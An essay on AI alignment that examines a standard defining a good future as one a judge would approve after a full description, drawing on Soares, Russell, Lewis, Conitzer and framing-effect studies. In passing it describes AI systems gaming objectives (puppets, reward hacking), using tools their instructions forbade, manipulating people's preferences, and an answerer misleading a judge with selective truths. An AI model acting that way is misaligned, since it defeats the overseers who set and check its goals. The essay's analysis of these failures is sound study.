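# Defining a good outcome as a future that would still seem good when fully described

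## What the standard says and why it was proposed

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Part of the work is deciding what that is. A designer who gives a goal to a very capable system needs some account of a good outcome, and the obvious way to write one, as a list of the things people value, tends to leave something out. One alternative does without the list and defines a good outcome by the approval it would get:

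> A future is good exactly when people would still call it good after hearing a full and exhaustive description of it.

A future, in this sense, is a complete possible history of the world from now on, including the way it comes about.

### The formula

Write W for the set of all possible futures. The standard then picks out a subset G, the good ones:

> G = { w ∈ W : J(D(w), C) = "good" }

A future w belongs to G when the judge J, given the description D(w) under conditions C, would call it good.

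Suppose a woman wishes for a cure for her daughter's leukaemia. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists things a superintelligent machine might do if its only goal were to cure cancer without harming the patient: steal resources, spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnap people as test subjects. If the machine finds the cure by kidnapping people, w is the whole history, including the kidnappings. D(w) is an account of that history, and it is full only if it omits nothing that would change the judge's verdict. "Your daughter will be well by March" is accurate but far from full. J, the judge, might be the mother, the families of the missing people, or humanity at large. C is the state in which the judge decides. The mother might well answer differently if she read the account over several weeks,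 rested and free to ask questions, than if she read it at the bedside on the night the doctors give up. C also includes any idealisation, which is a change made to the judge before the verdict counts, such as more information, more time or fewer biases.

The formula is a template, since each choice of J, D and C gives a different set G. A bad choice leads to either a false acceptance, where a bad future passes, or a false rejection, where a good one fails.

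The standard sorts futures into good and not good, but does not rank them within either group. A future where the cure arrives in 2030 and one where it arrives in 2045 may both be in G, and the formula does not favour the earlier date. A mildly disappointing century and the extinction of humanity both fall outside G, so a system that simply maximised its chance of landing in G would treat them as equally bad. Few people would want that, so anyone who needs trade-offs has to take a ranking from somewhere else.

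Asking only for a yes-or-no verdict may have a compensating advantage. Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that impossibility theorems in ethics appear to rule out any formal specification of what is good for a population that respects strong human intuitions. His argument concerns the social welfare function, a rule that evaluates outcomes for everyone together, and a yes-or-no verdict requires less than that. It is unclear how much this helps, because a judge who weighs one group's losses against another's to reach a verdict is presumably doing some ranking in private.

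### What lists leave out

*AIs as Modern Genies* collects old stories in which a wish comes true exactly as worded but leaves out something the wisher had in mind. Tithonus receives immortality without youth and withers. The sorcerer's apprentice gets his water, but it floods the house.

An incomplete wish does limited damage when the helper is weak. Soares explains why the damage grows with the power of the search, using Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognise positive emotion in human faces, voices and posture, then have an intelligent system bring about as much recognised emotion as possible. In almost all human experience, the human-shaped objects that look happy are people, roughly two metres tall and of full moral worth, so nobody thinks to mention size or worth, and the goal covers only the number. But the system can make the most objects if they are small and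 need few resources, so it ends up making vast quantities of miniature animatronic puppets that trigger the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Soares takes from Stuart Russell the general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push the remaining ones to extreme values.

Adding the missing item does not help much. If designers forbid puppets, the system drugs people; if they forbid drugs, it stimulates the pleasure centres of people's brains. Each patch blocks one method, but the system still maximises the same count. Designers also cannot be confident that they have thought of every variable that matters. Soares cites an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002, in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. On the physical hardware, the algorithm instead turned the tracks of the circuit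 board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, a possibility the experimenters had never considered.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) apply a similar test to whole moral theories. They imagine a genie that can reshape the universe, takes everything literally, and will enforce whatever moral principles it receives. If the principle is to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running the most pleasurable experience in an endless loop. If the principle is to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If the principle is to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground, because that is easier than satisfying the desires they have now.

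This argument persuades through the reader's own reaction. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a future in enough detail to show what the theory omitted, the reader recoils, and they take this as a sign that people value more than pleasure. The full-description standard turns this test for bad definitions into the definition of a good outcome. If the description hides nothing, the judge sees whatever would have been left off a list, so nobody has to think of it in advance.

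The standard also has an advantage over waiting for complaints, because it can count a future as bad even if no one in it is able to object. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that makes whatever result its user defines overwhelmingly likely. The pump has a regret button, and it steers away from any future in which the user presses it. The button does not make the user safe. If she wants her aged mother out of a burning building, a future in which a flaming beam crushes the user before she can reach the button still scores very well. Under the standard, the verdict is the one a hypothetical judge would give after considering the whole history from outside, so nothing that happens in w can prevent the judge from objecting.

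The argument has a gap, though, because a complete description exposes an omission only to a judge who cares about what was omitted. If the mother reads about the kidnappings and does not care, the cure still counts as a good outcome. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment (2020)* considers aligning AI with the preferences a person would have if informed and instrumentally rational, meaning good at choosing means to ends. According to the paper, this should avoid many errors caused by limited information and poor reasoning. But the paper also points out, following David Hume, that such a person could still have any ends at all, including harm to themselves or others, so designers may still have to restrict what the system can do.

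### Direct and indirect specification

Direct specification means writing down what is good, as a list, a set of rules or a mathematical function over outcomes, while indirect specification means giving the system a procedure for finding it out. Soares compares the choice with recognising cats in a video stream. Nobody can write a reliable rule by hand for picking out cats, but people can build a system that learns to recognise them.

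*Friendly Artificial Intelligence (2014)* argues that, leaving quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal for the whole future of life would specify the arrangement of every particle at the end of time. A strictly direct approach would have to go that far, and it would still fall short of the standard, because a list of final positions doesn't account for who suffered along the way. The paper also expresses doubt that words like "happy", "meaningful" and "good", which it traces to human evolution, have rigorous definitions for an AI system to find. The standard doesn't require the designer to define these words, because the judge already knows how to use them.

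Some indirect methods have the same problem as lists. Soares imagines a system that learns values from labelled examples, with happy people rated high and pointless suffering rated low. The simplest pattern that fits such data may again be human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness, because nobody thought to include a puppet and mark it worthless. Under the standard, the judge evaluates the particular future in question, including any puppets in it, rather than relying on a pattern drawn from other cases.

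The designer always has to specify something directly, though. Here it is J, D and C, and the hope is that these are easier to get right than the whole of human value. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend a related approach, in which the system aims at the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wish to have. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which they quote, applies this to humanity as a whole. They note that it leaves open which procedure to use and why, whose values to start from, how far different people's values would converge, and whether anyone could carry out the computation. They also see a benefit in using a procedure, because it leaves room for moral progress, whereas a fixed list would freeze the values people happened to hold when it was written.

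A good specification does not make a system follow it. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient" (2026)* connects genie-like behaviour in present AI systems with reward hacking, where a system finds an unintended way to score well. It also mentions a test in which AIs under pressure used tools that their instructions had explicitly forbidden, so an omission in the instructions cannot explain the failure. Soares makes the same distinction in theory, arguing that a system may understand precisely what its makers intended and have no motive to do it, much as people who know what sex evolved for still use contraceptives. The standard addresses what the goal should be, so even if it succeeded, a system might still not pursue that goal.

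### Three uses of the verdict

The judge's verdict on a future can make that future good, serve as evidence that it is good, and be the goal people aim for. A jury's verdict similarly makes a defendant legally guilty, is evidence that he committed the crime, and is what the lawyers are trying to win. It is easy to argue about one of these roles while having another in mind.

On the constitutive use, the judge's approval is what makes the future good. If the description is full and the conditions hold, the judge cannot be wrong, so a false acceptance can come only from a flawed test, such as one with an abridged description or an exhausted judge. On the evidential use, a future is good or bad independently of the verdict, and informed approval is evidence that it is good. The judge can then sometimes be wrong even in a properly run test. Muehlhauser and Helm use their readers this way when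 they test moral theories. The third use is as a target for an AI system, which searches for futures in G and tries to bring one about.

An objection to one use may not apply to the others. Suppose a fully informed and perfectly consistent judge approves of torture. This is a serious problem for the constitutive use, because the judge's approval is the only standard and torture would meet it. It matters much less to someone who treats approval as evidence and has reason to think that real judges are seldom like that. Now suppose that no human being could ever take in a full description. That is a practical obstacle for anyone who wants evidence, because they need an actual verdict. It doesn't affect the constitutive use, which requires only that the judge *would* approve.

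When the standard is used as a target, a search through an enormous number of futures for one judged "good" may find one that is judged good because of a flaw in the judge, just as a search for happy faces would turn up puppets. This risk is much lower when a panel reads a handful of ordinary proposals, and it is absent when the standard is a philosophical definition that nobody optimises for.

### Firth, Lewis and idealising subjectivism

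Philosophers developed the constitutive use without machines in mind. A summary of ideal observer theory from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, credits David Hume and Adam Smith with early versions and Roderick Firth with a more sophisticated modern one. Firth set out his version in a 1952 article, "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". On these theories, an act is right if, and because, an ideal observer would approve of it.

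Firth's observer knows every nonmoral fact, is omnipercipient (able to picture all of those facts vividly), and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. If the observer also knew which acts are right, the theory would be circular, because it would explain rightness by the reaction of someone who already knew what was right. The same restriction applies to D. On the constitutive use, a description of the cure may report the kidnappings and what they were like for the victims, but not that they were wrong. Firth's observer fits the formula less well in another respect, since he has no stake in what he judges and people who judge their own future have a very large one.

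David Lewis's version replaces the observer with "us". Lewis presented it in a 1989 symposium (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), the reprint of his paper, opens with a schematic definition on which a thing of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis then raises five questions that correspond closely to the parts of this definition.

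| Lewis's question | Part of the formula | In the case of the cure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What attitude is "valuing"? | The verdict "good" | Is the mother's relief enough, or must she judge the whole history good? |
| What category of things can be values? | W, the set of whole futures | Does she judge the cure, or the history that contains it? |
| What conditions are ideal? | C, together with the fullness of D | Does she decide at the bedside, or after weeks with the complete file? |
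| Who are "we"? | J | The mother, the victims' families, or everyone? |
| What is the modal status of the equivalence? | The link between being in G and being good | If people came to approve of kidnapping, would kidnapping be good? |

Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. He calls the theory naturalistic because it reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology, and subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes. An opinion about value can still be mistaken if it was formed in poor conditions.

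The question about modal status is whether the equivalence holds however people might have been, or only for people as they are. An AI system could make this question practical. Lewis denies that his theory quite implies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he admits that "it comes too close for comfort". If J means whoever is alive in w, a system can get a bad future into G by altering the people in it. For example, the people whom Muehlhauser and Helm imagine lying on the ground would approve of lying on the ground. If J means people as they are now, altering the future's inhabitants does not help get that future into G.

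*Constructive Alignment (2026)*, a formal paper on how AI systems change their users' preferences, defines reflective endorsement using the preferences a person has at the end of a trajectory. Endorsement is a matter of degree and depends on whether the person would then prefer some readily available revision of the trajectory. This measure captures regret that the person might not have foreseen earlier. Used alone, however, it would also give a full score to a trajectory that had manufactured the person's approval.

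Michael Smith's part of the 1989 symposium gives a theory of rightness, whereas Lewis's theory concerns value in general. Smith wanted rightness to depend on more than how "we" happen to be disposed. He holds that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by principles that bind every rational creature. He contrasts this with love of one's home city. Someone who grows up in Leningrad loves Leningrad and someone who grows up in Berlin loves Berlin, and neither is mistaken. Smith thinks people are right to panic at the idea that caring about justice might be like that. If he is correct, the choice of J matters much less, because any judge who reasons well will reach the same verdict on what is right. But he grants that if no such principles exist, all judgements of rightness are strictly speaking false, unless we revise what we mean by the word. Lewis thought it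 would not help to relabel the disposition to value genuine values as a kind of rationality, and on his view it still matters a great deal who "we" are.

Lewis's theory is a form of what is now often called idealising subjectivism, the view that something is intrinsically valuable for a person if and only if, and because, that person would have a favourable attitude towards it after some process of idealisation. The words "and because" make this view subjectivist. Without them, the equivalence could hold because the goodness of a future is itself one of the facts that a fully informed judge would discover. The judge would then approve of good futures because they were good, and the approval would be evidence of their goodness. Full-information accounts of a person's good are closely related to idealising subjectivism. Loeb (1995) traces them to the ideas that value must be able to move the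 valuer and that informed motives improve on uninformed ones.

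## What a full description of a future would have to contain

A full description omits nothing that would change the judge's verdict. This definition gives a test for descriptions but doesn't specify what form they should take. Firth's ideal observer knew every nonmoral fact and could also imagine those facts vividly, but real people often have only one of these abilities. A historian of the Somme probably knows more facts about the battle than a soldier who fought in it, but the soldier knows what it was like.

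### Four readings of "fully described"

In the earlier example, the mother's machine finds a leukaemia cure by kidnapping people as test subjects. A full description of that future could mean at least four things.

| Reading | What the mother receives | What she could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A physical record | The state of every particle at every moment | In practice everything, since she cannot find the kidnappings among the numbers |
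| An exhaustive account in human concepts | A history in ordinary language that skips no person and no event | How any of it feels, and anything for which no word exists |
| A lived experience | The future as it is to live through it | Whatever the person whose life she lives through never finds out |
| True answers | A truthful reply to each question she asks | Whatever she does not think to ask |

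A judge needs to know who in a future gets what they want, and even a complete physical record doesn't state this directly. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) starts from a purely physical history and assigns probabilities to the preferences each structure in it might have. A structure may have no preferences or several. It is less likely to have a given aim if many other structures would serve that aim about as well. For example, a stone lies still, but so does almost any other object, so its stillness is poor evidence that it wants to lie still. Two people with the same complete record could therefore disagree about whether anyone in it was satisfied.

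### Russell's two films

A judge who experiences a life does not have to infer from particles how it goes. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines a person who watches two films, each showing "in sufficient detail and breadth a future life you might lead" and so complete that it amounts to a virtual experience. He claims that the person could then say which life they prefer, or that they are indifferent. He first uses the films to argue that adults have roughly consistent preferences over future lives. He later uses them to explain what he means by "preferences", which cover everything a person might care about, however far ahead.

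Russell wants futures shown as films because people usually choose with little description of their options. In his example, a careers counsellor tells Alice, who is leaving school, that she could be a librarian or a coal miner. She doesn't know whether she would mind coal dust more than book dust, how to make the best of either job, or whether the local mine will stay open. Her hesitation is therefore little evidence of which life she would prefer. He thinks that question still has an answer, as does the question of whether someone will like durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage. A plot summary of each life may not reveal Alice's preference in advance.

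He admits that nobody could run the test, but he expects that in many cases a clear preference would emerge long before the film-makers had filled in every detail. He also says the claim may be stronger than he needs. To avoid catastrophe, it is enough that adults can recognise a catastrophic future when someone describes it in great detail. This weaker claim is closer than the comparison of two films to the standard's yes-or-no verdict, but it supports only half of that verdict, because people who can recognise and reject a catastrophe may still be unable to tell a good future from a mediocre one.

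Each film also shows only one life, while the standard requires a description of the whole world. The film of the mother's life shows her daughter recovering, but it leaves out the kidnappings if the mother never learns about them. Russell does hold that people's preferences extend to the lives of others, so perhaps "breadth" should cover the laboratory as well. But then the film has to leave her point of view, and it is no longer a virtual experience of a life she might lead. She could live through everyone's life in turn, but at normal speed 8 billion lives of 80 years would take her 640 billion years.

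Seeing a life from the inside raises another difficulty when a machine has rewired people to want only to lie on the ground. A judge who takes on their desires along with their sensations will be content and may approve for that reason. If she keeps her own desires, she will be bored and won't experience what they do.

She also judges the film afterwards, from memory. Russell describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds, and on another occasion did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15 degrees. Most preferred to repeat the longer version, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember mainly the worst moment and the last one, and largely neglect duration. She might likewise overrate an eighty-year film that ends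 pleasantly.

In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) prefers interactive visualisations to films. In his 2012 design, an AI system connects models of living people to visualisations of possible futures, and the modelled people give each future a value between 0 and 1. Interaction would help the mother a good deal, because she could leave her kitchen and look inside the laboratory, though she would still have to decide where to look.

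### How long a written account would be

Suppose instead that she gets the history in ordinary language, with one page for each year of each life. For 8 billion people who live 80 years each, that makes 640 billion pages. At two minutes a page, reading them day and night would take her about 2.4 million years.

One page a year also gives little detail. The page for the year in which the daughter falls ill and recovers might hold the diagnosis, the treatment and a sentence about school. The account has no room for people born later or for animals. It also covers only one future, and choosing between futures requires several. To convey how many possible futures there are, Russell estimates that a person makes about twenty trillion choices of muscle movement in a lifetime. He then imagines a computer at the limits of physics, a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest existing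 machine, that lists every possible sequence of English words. After a year, it would have reached sequences of eleven words.

A judge who read for eight hours every day for a year would finish 87,600 pages, or about one page in 7.3 million. So any description one person can use is a summary.

If all 8 billion people shared the reading, each would have 80 pages and could finish in under three hours. But somebody would then have to combine their scores, and adding them up is only right if the value of a life is the sum of the values of its parts. Russell traces that idea to an assumption called stationarity, under which if two futures begin with the same event and you prefer one of them, you still prefer it once the event is over. He says rational people need not satisfy it. Someone might prefer a life whose five stretches score 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to one that scores 10 throughout, even though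 the second has the higher total. A reader who saw only the third stretch of the first life would report the 40 without knowing that the other four scored 0.

### Who decides what matters

Somebody has to choose the 87,600 pages, and *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of the last third of Russell's book, raises this as an objection to the films. It argues that even an enormously powerful computer could not compare lives atom by atom and would have to abstract, then asks where the abstraction should start.

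The objection is more serious for the standard than for the films, because the standard was supposed to replace a list of values. Write R(w) for the complete record of a future and S(w) for a summary of it. The summary is good enough if

> J(S(w), C) = J(R(w), C)

that is, if the judge would give the same verdict on both. Nobody can check this directly, because the right-hand side takes 2.4 million years to read. Whoever writes the summary has to guess what would sway the judge. Suppose the designers tell the writer to report deaths, illnesses, incomes and the number of happy faces. They have then written a list of values after all, and the miniature puppets would do well on it, because the list does not mention size. In this form the standard has not escaped the problem with lists. It has moved the list from the goal into the description.

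The best reply is to let the judge choose the questions. The person or machine answering then needs to know the facts, and the judge's values determine what she asks. If the mother cares how the laboratory tested the cure, she can ask, and nobody had to predict that she would. Questions also solve much of the size problem, since one answer can cover the whole record. A one-word answer to "Is anyone held against their will?" covers 8 billion lives. Asking "Who has the worst life, and what happens in it?" takes her to a page she would have had almost no chance of finding by reading at random.

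She may still fail to ask, especially in the week her daughter comes home. She could finish by asking, "What have I not asked about that would change my mind?" But the answerer needs some knowledge of her values to answer that, so the reasoning is still circular, though much less so. The answerer only needs to recognise that a fact could matter to her, and can leave her to decide in which direction and how much. A stranger could tell her that the test subjects were captives without knowing whether she would accept a cure on those terms. An answerer who is unsure whether a fact is relevant should mention it, because hearing an irrelevant fact takes her two minutes, while missing a relevant one may lead her to the wrong verdict.

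A rough idea of what people care about is therefore probably enough for ordinary futures. It is less reliable for strange ones, where what matters may be something nobody has had to care about before. The reply also assumes that whoever answers her has no stake in the verdict, because an answerer that wanted a favorable verdict could mislead her using only true statements.

In a passage that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating those predictions as highly uncertain and incomplete. His plan has no judge who reads or watches a description of the future. A machine that was very good at these predictions could identify which facts a description should mention, but it could also predict the person's verdict without producing one. The description would then be useful mainly as a check on the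 machine.

### Concepts the judge lacks

A judge can only ask about things she has concepts for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer (2025) expects a superintelligent AI to have options that no human could have imagined. No human can give an example of such an option, so he uses an analogy in which ants have got humans to serve them. He sets aside how the ants managed this, assumes that they remain ordinary ants, and tells the story through imaginary memoirs by the humans.

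In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They drop the animals beside ant colonies and spear them there, but some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and no one can explain it to them afterwards because they can't understand what an anteater farm is. An accurate account in ant concepts might say that anteaters come and humans kill them, which would sound very good to the ants.

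In another memoir, humans have filled Mars with laboratories and are expanding through the galaxy, all to keep the ants safe. They have left the hills exactly as they were because the Ant Hill is sacred, so a description using only ant concepts would show no change.

Other readings of "fully described" don't help the ants much. The physical record includes the farms, but no ant could find them in it. An ant that lives through the future meets the same anteaters as before, and no ant will ask about farming. Conitzer also has a memoir in which the humans are only allowed to pass on information. They tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants.

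A judge under the standard is in a somewhat better position than those ants, who needed to understand the fungus because they had to act on the information themselves. A judge only has to approve or reject a result, and an ant may understand "most of the colony survives" even if it can't understand the treatment. The same is true of the farms, if the harm is more dead ants. When a strange cause has effects that the judge already cares about, describing the effects may be enough.

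It is not enough when the thing at stake is new. In the last memoir, an engineer builds spaceships that carry ants at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, despite disagreement among its members, that the ants would likely want this if they could understand it. Conitzer doubts that it is meaningful to ask what the ants would want in that case, because ants that understood the trip would no longer be the ants they are.

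How far humans resemble the ants is an open question. Conitzer considers the reply that language, culture and help from AI could let people learn enough to give useful opinions, even if it took generations. He finds this reply more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to the maximum, but he sees no basis for confidence in it. He notes that people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. But that example also seems to support the reply, because patients with no grasp of quantum physics make sensible decisions about whether to have an MRI scan.

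### Words that already judge

Even where the words exist, it is unclear whether the description may use them. Suppose we write in the account of the cure that the laboratory treated its captives cruelly. "Cruelly" conveys that someone caused suffering on purpose or without caring, and it also condemns them. Philosophers call such words thick, in contrast to thin words like "wrong", which condemn but describe very little. As with Firth's observer, "wrong" has to stay out of the description if the judge's approval is what makes a future good. It is harder to decide whether thick words must stay out too.

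If the describer may use words like "freely", the describer does part of the judging. Someone might honestly summarize the lives of the people who lie on the ground as "everyone lives freely", since nobody stops them from getting up. But the judge should decide whether those people are free.

If the describer may not use words like "cruel", the account has to say that the staff left the captives without water for two days although there was a tap in the corridor. This is arguably better, because the mother can judge for herself that it was cruel. But it is longer, and she can no longer ask whether anyone in the whole future suffers cruelty, which is one of her most useful questions. She needs a list of all the forms that cruelty can take instead, and the list will have gaps for the same reasons that lists of values do.

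One compromise is to let the answerer use thick words as an index to plain descriptions. It may say that 40,000 people suffer cruelty, as long as the judge can read any of those cases in plain terms. She will then notice if it applies the word too freely, but to find cases it failed to count, she also has to read a sample of the lives it judged fine. Even plain terms aren't always neutral, since experiments show that two accurate wordings of the same outcome can produce different verdicts.

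### The path, the risks and the minds

A full description has to cover how the future came about as well as its final state, because a cure that volunteers helped to test and one that required kidnapping people can lead to the same result.

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, gives a reason for a full description to include more than events. In Wright's example, a patient refuses needed treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows the treatment would be better for her overall. Wright worries that a machine built around preferences over future lives would conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into it. On the Kantian view Wright defends, the machine should first respect her decision and only then help her with the fear. Both courses may end with a healthy patient, so a full description has to include whether she decided for herself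 or was forced or manipulated. A Kantian would still object if the person judging the future treated her will as one more feature of it, to be weighed against her health.

Formal work on goals usually describes the path to an outcome as well as the outcome itself. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines whether a single numerical signal can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. It represents a history as a sequence of observations and actions (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, ...), which allows preferences to distinguish two routes to the same end. However, the observations and actions all belong to one agent, so these histories, like the film of the mother's life, leave out events that never reach the agent.

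The preferences in that paper apply to probability distributions over histories, so they can take account of risk. A rule for choosing actions, called a policy, gives rise to a distribution Dₙ over histories of each length n, and the paper compares two policies as follows:

> π₁ ≿ π₂ exactly when there is some N such that Dₙ(π₁) ≿ Dₙ(π₂) for every n ≥ N

Here ≿ means "is at least as good as". The first policy is at least as good as the second if its distribution is at least as good at every length from some point onwards. The comparison therefore works even for endless histories, which no judge could finish reading.

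Probabilities matter because an account of what happens can leave out the risks that were taken. Suppose a laboratory runs an experiment in 2041 that, on the best evidence available, has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and it goes well. Even if life afterwards were delightful, many people would refuse to call that future good once they knew the odds, and for them a description without the odds is incomplete. But someone who only watches events unfold may never learn the odds, because they concern histories that did not happen.

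An AI system faces this problem whenever it acts, because it can choose its action but not the whole history that follows. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, therefore describes human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". On that view, the judge needs a description of each future that might result, along with its probability, and the 640 billion pages describe only one of those futures.

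She also has to know which beings in those futures are conscious. Fifty billion cheerful digital assistants might be fifty billion happy lives or none, and they might behave the same way in either case. A film shot from the assistants' point of view can't settle the question, because the film-maker would first have to decide that they have one. Whether physical facts settle it is also controversial. Conitzer refers to the philosopher Frank Jackson's colour scientist, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and doesn't know what it is like to see red, however capable she is. He considers an AI system in a similar position, which understands physics and neuroscience superbly but has no access to what it is like to be human. If such a system wrote the description, its author would lack this information.

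The mother can ask whether the assistants feel anything, but an honest answer might be only a probability that depends on a disputed theory of consciousness. Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligent AI may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. Describing a future to a judge presumably requires solving fewer of them, but it does seem to require solving the problem of consciousness whenever the future contains minds unlike the judge's own.

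## How the way a future is described changes whether it seems good

Two writers can agree on every fact about a future and still describe it differently. If 1,000 volunteers test a cure and 40 of them die, one writer may report 960 survivors and the other 40 deaths. Classic decision theory requires a rational person to respond to both reports in the same way, a condition known as description invariance. If D₁(w) and D₂(w) are both full descriptions of the same future, then

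> J(D₁(w), C) = J(D₂(w), C)

The standard depends on this condition because, without it, w can be in G under one wording and outside G under another, and nothing about w determines which answer is right.

### The disease problem

The best-known evidence that people violate description invariance is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people and choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. They described the results to some students as lives saved and to others as deaths.

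| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Share who chose the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 78% |

The programmes are the same in both rows. Tversky and Kahneman gave the "saved" version to 152 students in a classroom, and 72% chose the certain programme. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* gives the 78% figure for the other version.

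The effect has replicated well, although it is usually smaller than in the original classrooms. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes a replication across many laboratories that found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Another study, with more than 100,000 participants in 49 countries, found an effect of about the same size. In a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies, 63% of people chose the certain option when it was framed as a gain and 41% when it was framed as a loss, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 50 in the original. The effect also seems to persist in people who have seen the problem before. In *Online panels in social science research*, it appeared in every sample, and prior exposure made no significant difference to its size.

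None of this counts against the standard yet, because neither version is a full description. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader might reasonably take it to mean *at least* 200. Kühberger reports a 2001 experiment in which the political scientist James Druckman told participants that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die, and the framing effect disappeared. Several other studies also found no effect when both options were described completely, so a full description seemed to remove the effect.

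A much larger experiment suggests that it is only a partial one. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) analysed the answers of 1,697 American adults. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Some read the usual incomplete descriptions and others complete ones. In the original problem's numbers, a complete description of the certain option would be either "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved" or "200 people do not die and 400 people die".

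| Descriptions | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual, with half of the certain option missing | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |

Completing the descriptions removed more than half of the gap. In most of the earlier studies, fewer than 100 participants read complete descriptions, and DeKay thinks these studies may have missed the rest of the gap because of sampling error.

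His best explanation for the remainder is that people treat a negation as milder than a zero. In the gain wording, the bad half of the certain option is "400 people are not saved", which seems to bother readers less than the gamble's "no people are saved". In the loss wording, the good half of the certain option is "200 people do not die", which sounds less good than the gamble's "no people die". The certain option therefore looks a little better in the gain wording, though the facts are the same.

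Stating each major fact in a description in more than one way may help. Druckman used "saved" for the survivors and "die" for the dead, so neither group was described only by a negation. Kühberger thinks it is unclear whether the effect vanished because participants read about both outcomes or because they read both words. The effect persisted for DeKay's participants, who also read about both outcomes, so the choice of words seems important. Stating facts in several ways is easy for two programmes but much harder for 87,600 pages, where there are many choices of wording and nobody knows which ones matter.

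A gap of 9.9 points means that the wording decided about one choice in ten, and possibly more if some people moved in the opposite direction. But the two programmes save the same number of people on average, so participants had little reason to prefer either, and a small push could be enough. The mother who learns that her daughter's cure required kidnapping is probably not so close to indifferent. Wording matters most for borderline futures, where whether an outcome counts as good depends partly on how the writer describes it.

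The disease problem also asks people to choose between two options, whereas a judge evaluates one future, but wording could still affect that evaluation. When Kühberger and a colleague had people evaluate the options separately, the wording still changed their ratings of the certain option, although it hardly affected their ratings of the gamble. Food labels such as "80% lean" and "20% fat" have a similar effect, even though no risk is involved. A meta-analysis that Kühberger cites found that positive wording improved people's attitudes to food by 0.82 standard deviations but their intentions by only 0.05. The larger effect on attitudes is a difficulty for the standard, because a verdict is an attitude that the judge may never have to act on.

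Wording can also affect how people fill in what a description leaves out. A commenter on *My hobby running deranged surveys* compares two surveys about a hypothetical treatment that halts ageing. More people wanted the treatment when the question guaranteed physical and mental health. Without the guarantee, some presumably pictured centuries of frailty. A fuller description would correct them, but most descriptions of a good future are very short and leave readers to imagine nearly everything.

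### Utopias on a five-point scale

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog *Cold Takes*, tried to find out whether any described utopia has broad appeal. He explains in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that he collected visions from existing writings, picked the most appealing, added some of his own and had several hundred people rate them through the online platform Positly. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale.

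The description that scored best was of a world of personal freedom. It included the rule "If you aren't interfering with someone else's life, you can do whatever you want", and technology had made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they wanted. Karnofsky compares it to Robert Nozick's proposal, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, for a framework in which people can leave any community they dislike and start another. He had not expected it to win, since the respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left, yet a utopia he had written around government did "horribly".

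The winning text also ends with a promise that everyone feels happy, wealthy and fulfilled, which comes close to telling respondents how to judge it. The promise may have raised its score, though a version without it also ranked near the top.

Karnofsky thinks the scores were low because detailed utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because people get much of their satisfaction, and many of their friendships, from dealing with difficulties, and a world without conflict seems to have no room for that. They sound homogeneous because any specific picture of daily life will suit only a small part of the population. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, so an invented world always seems to be missing something.

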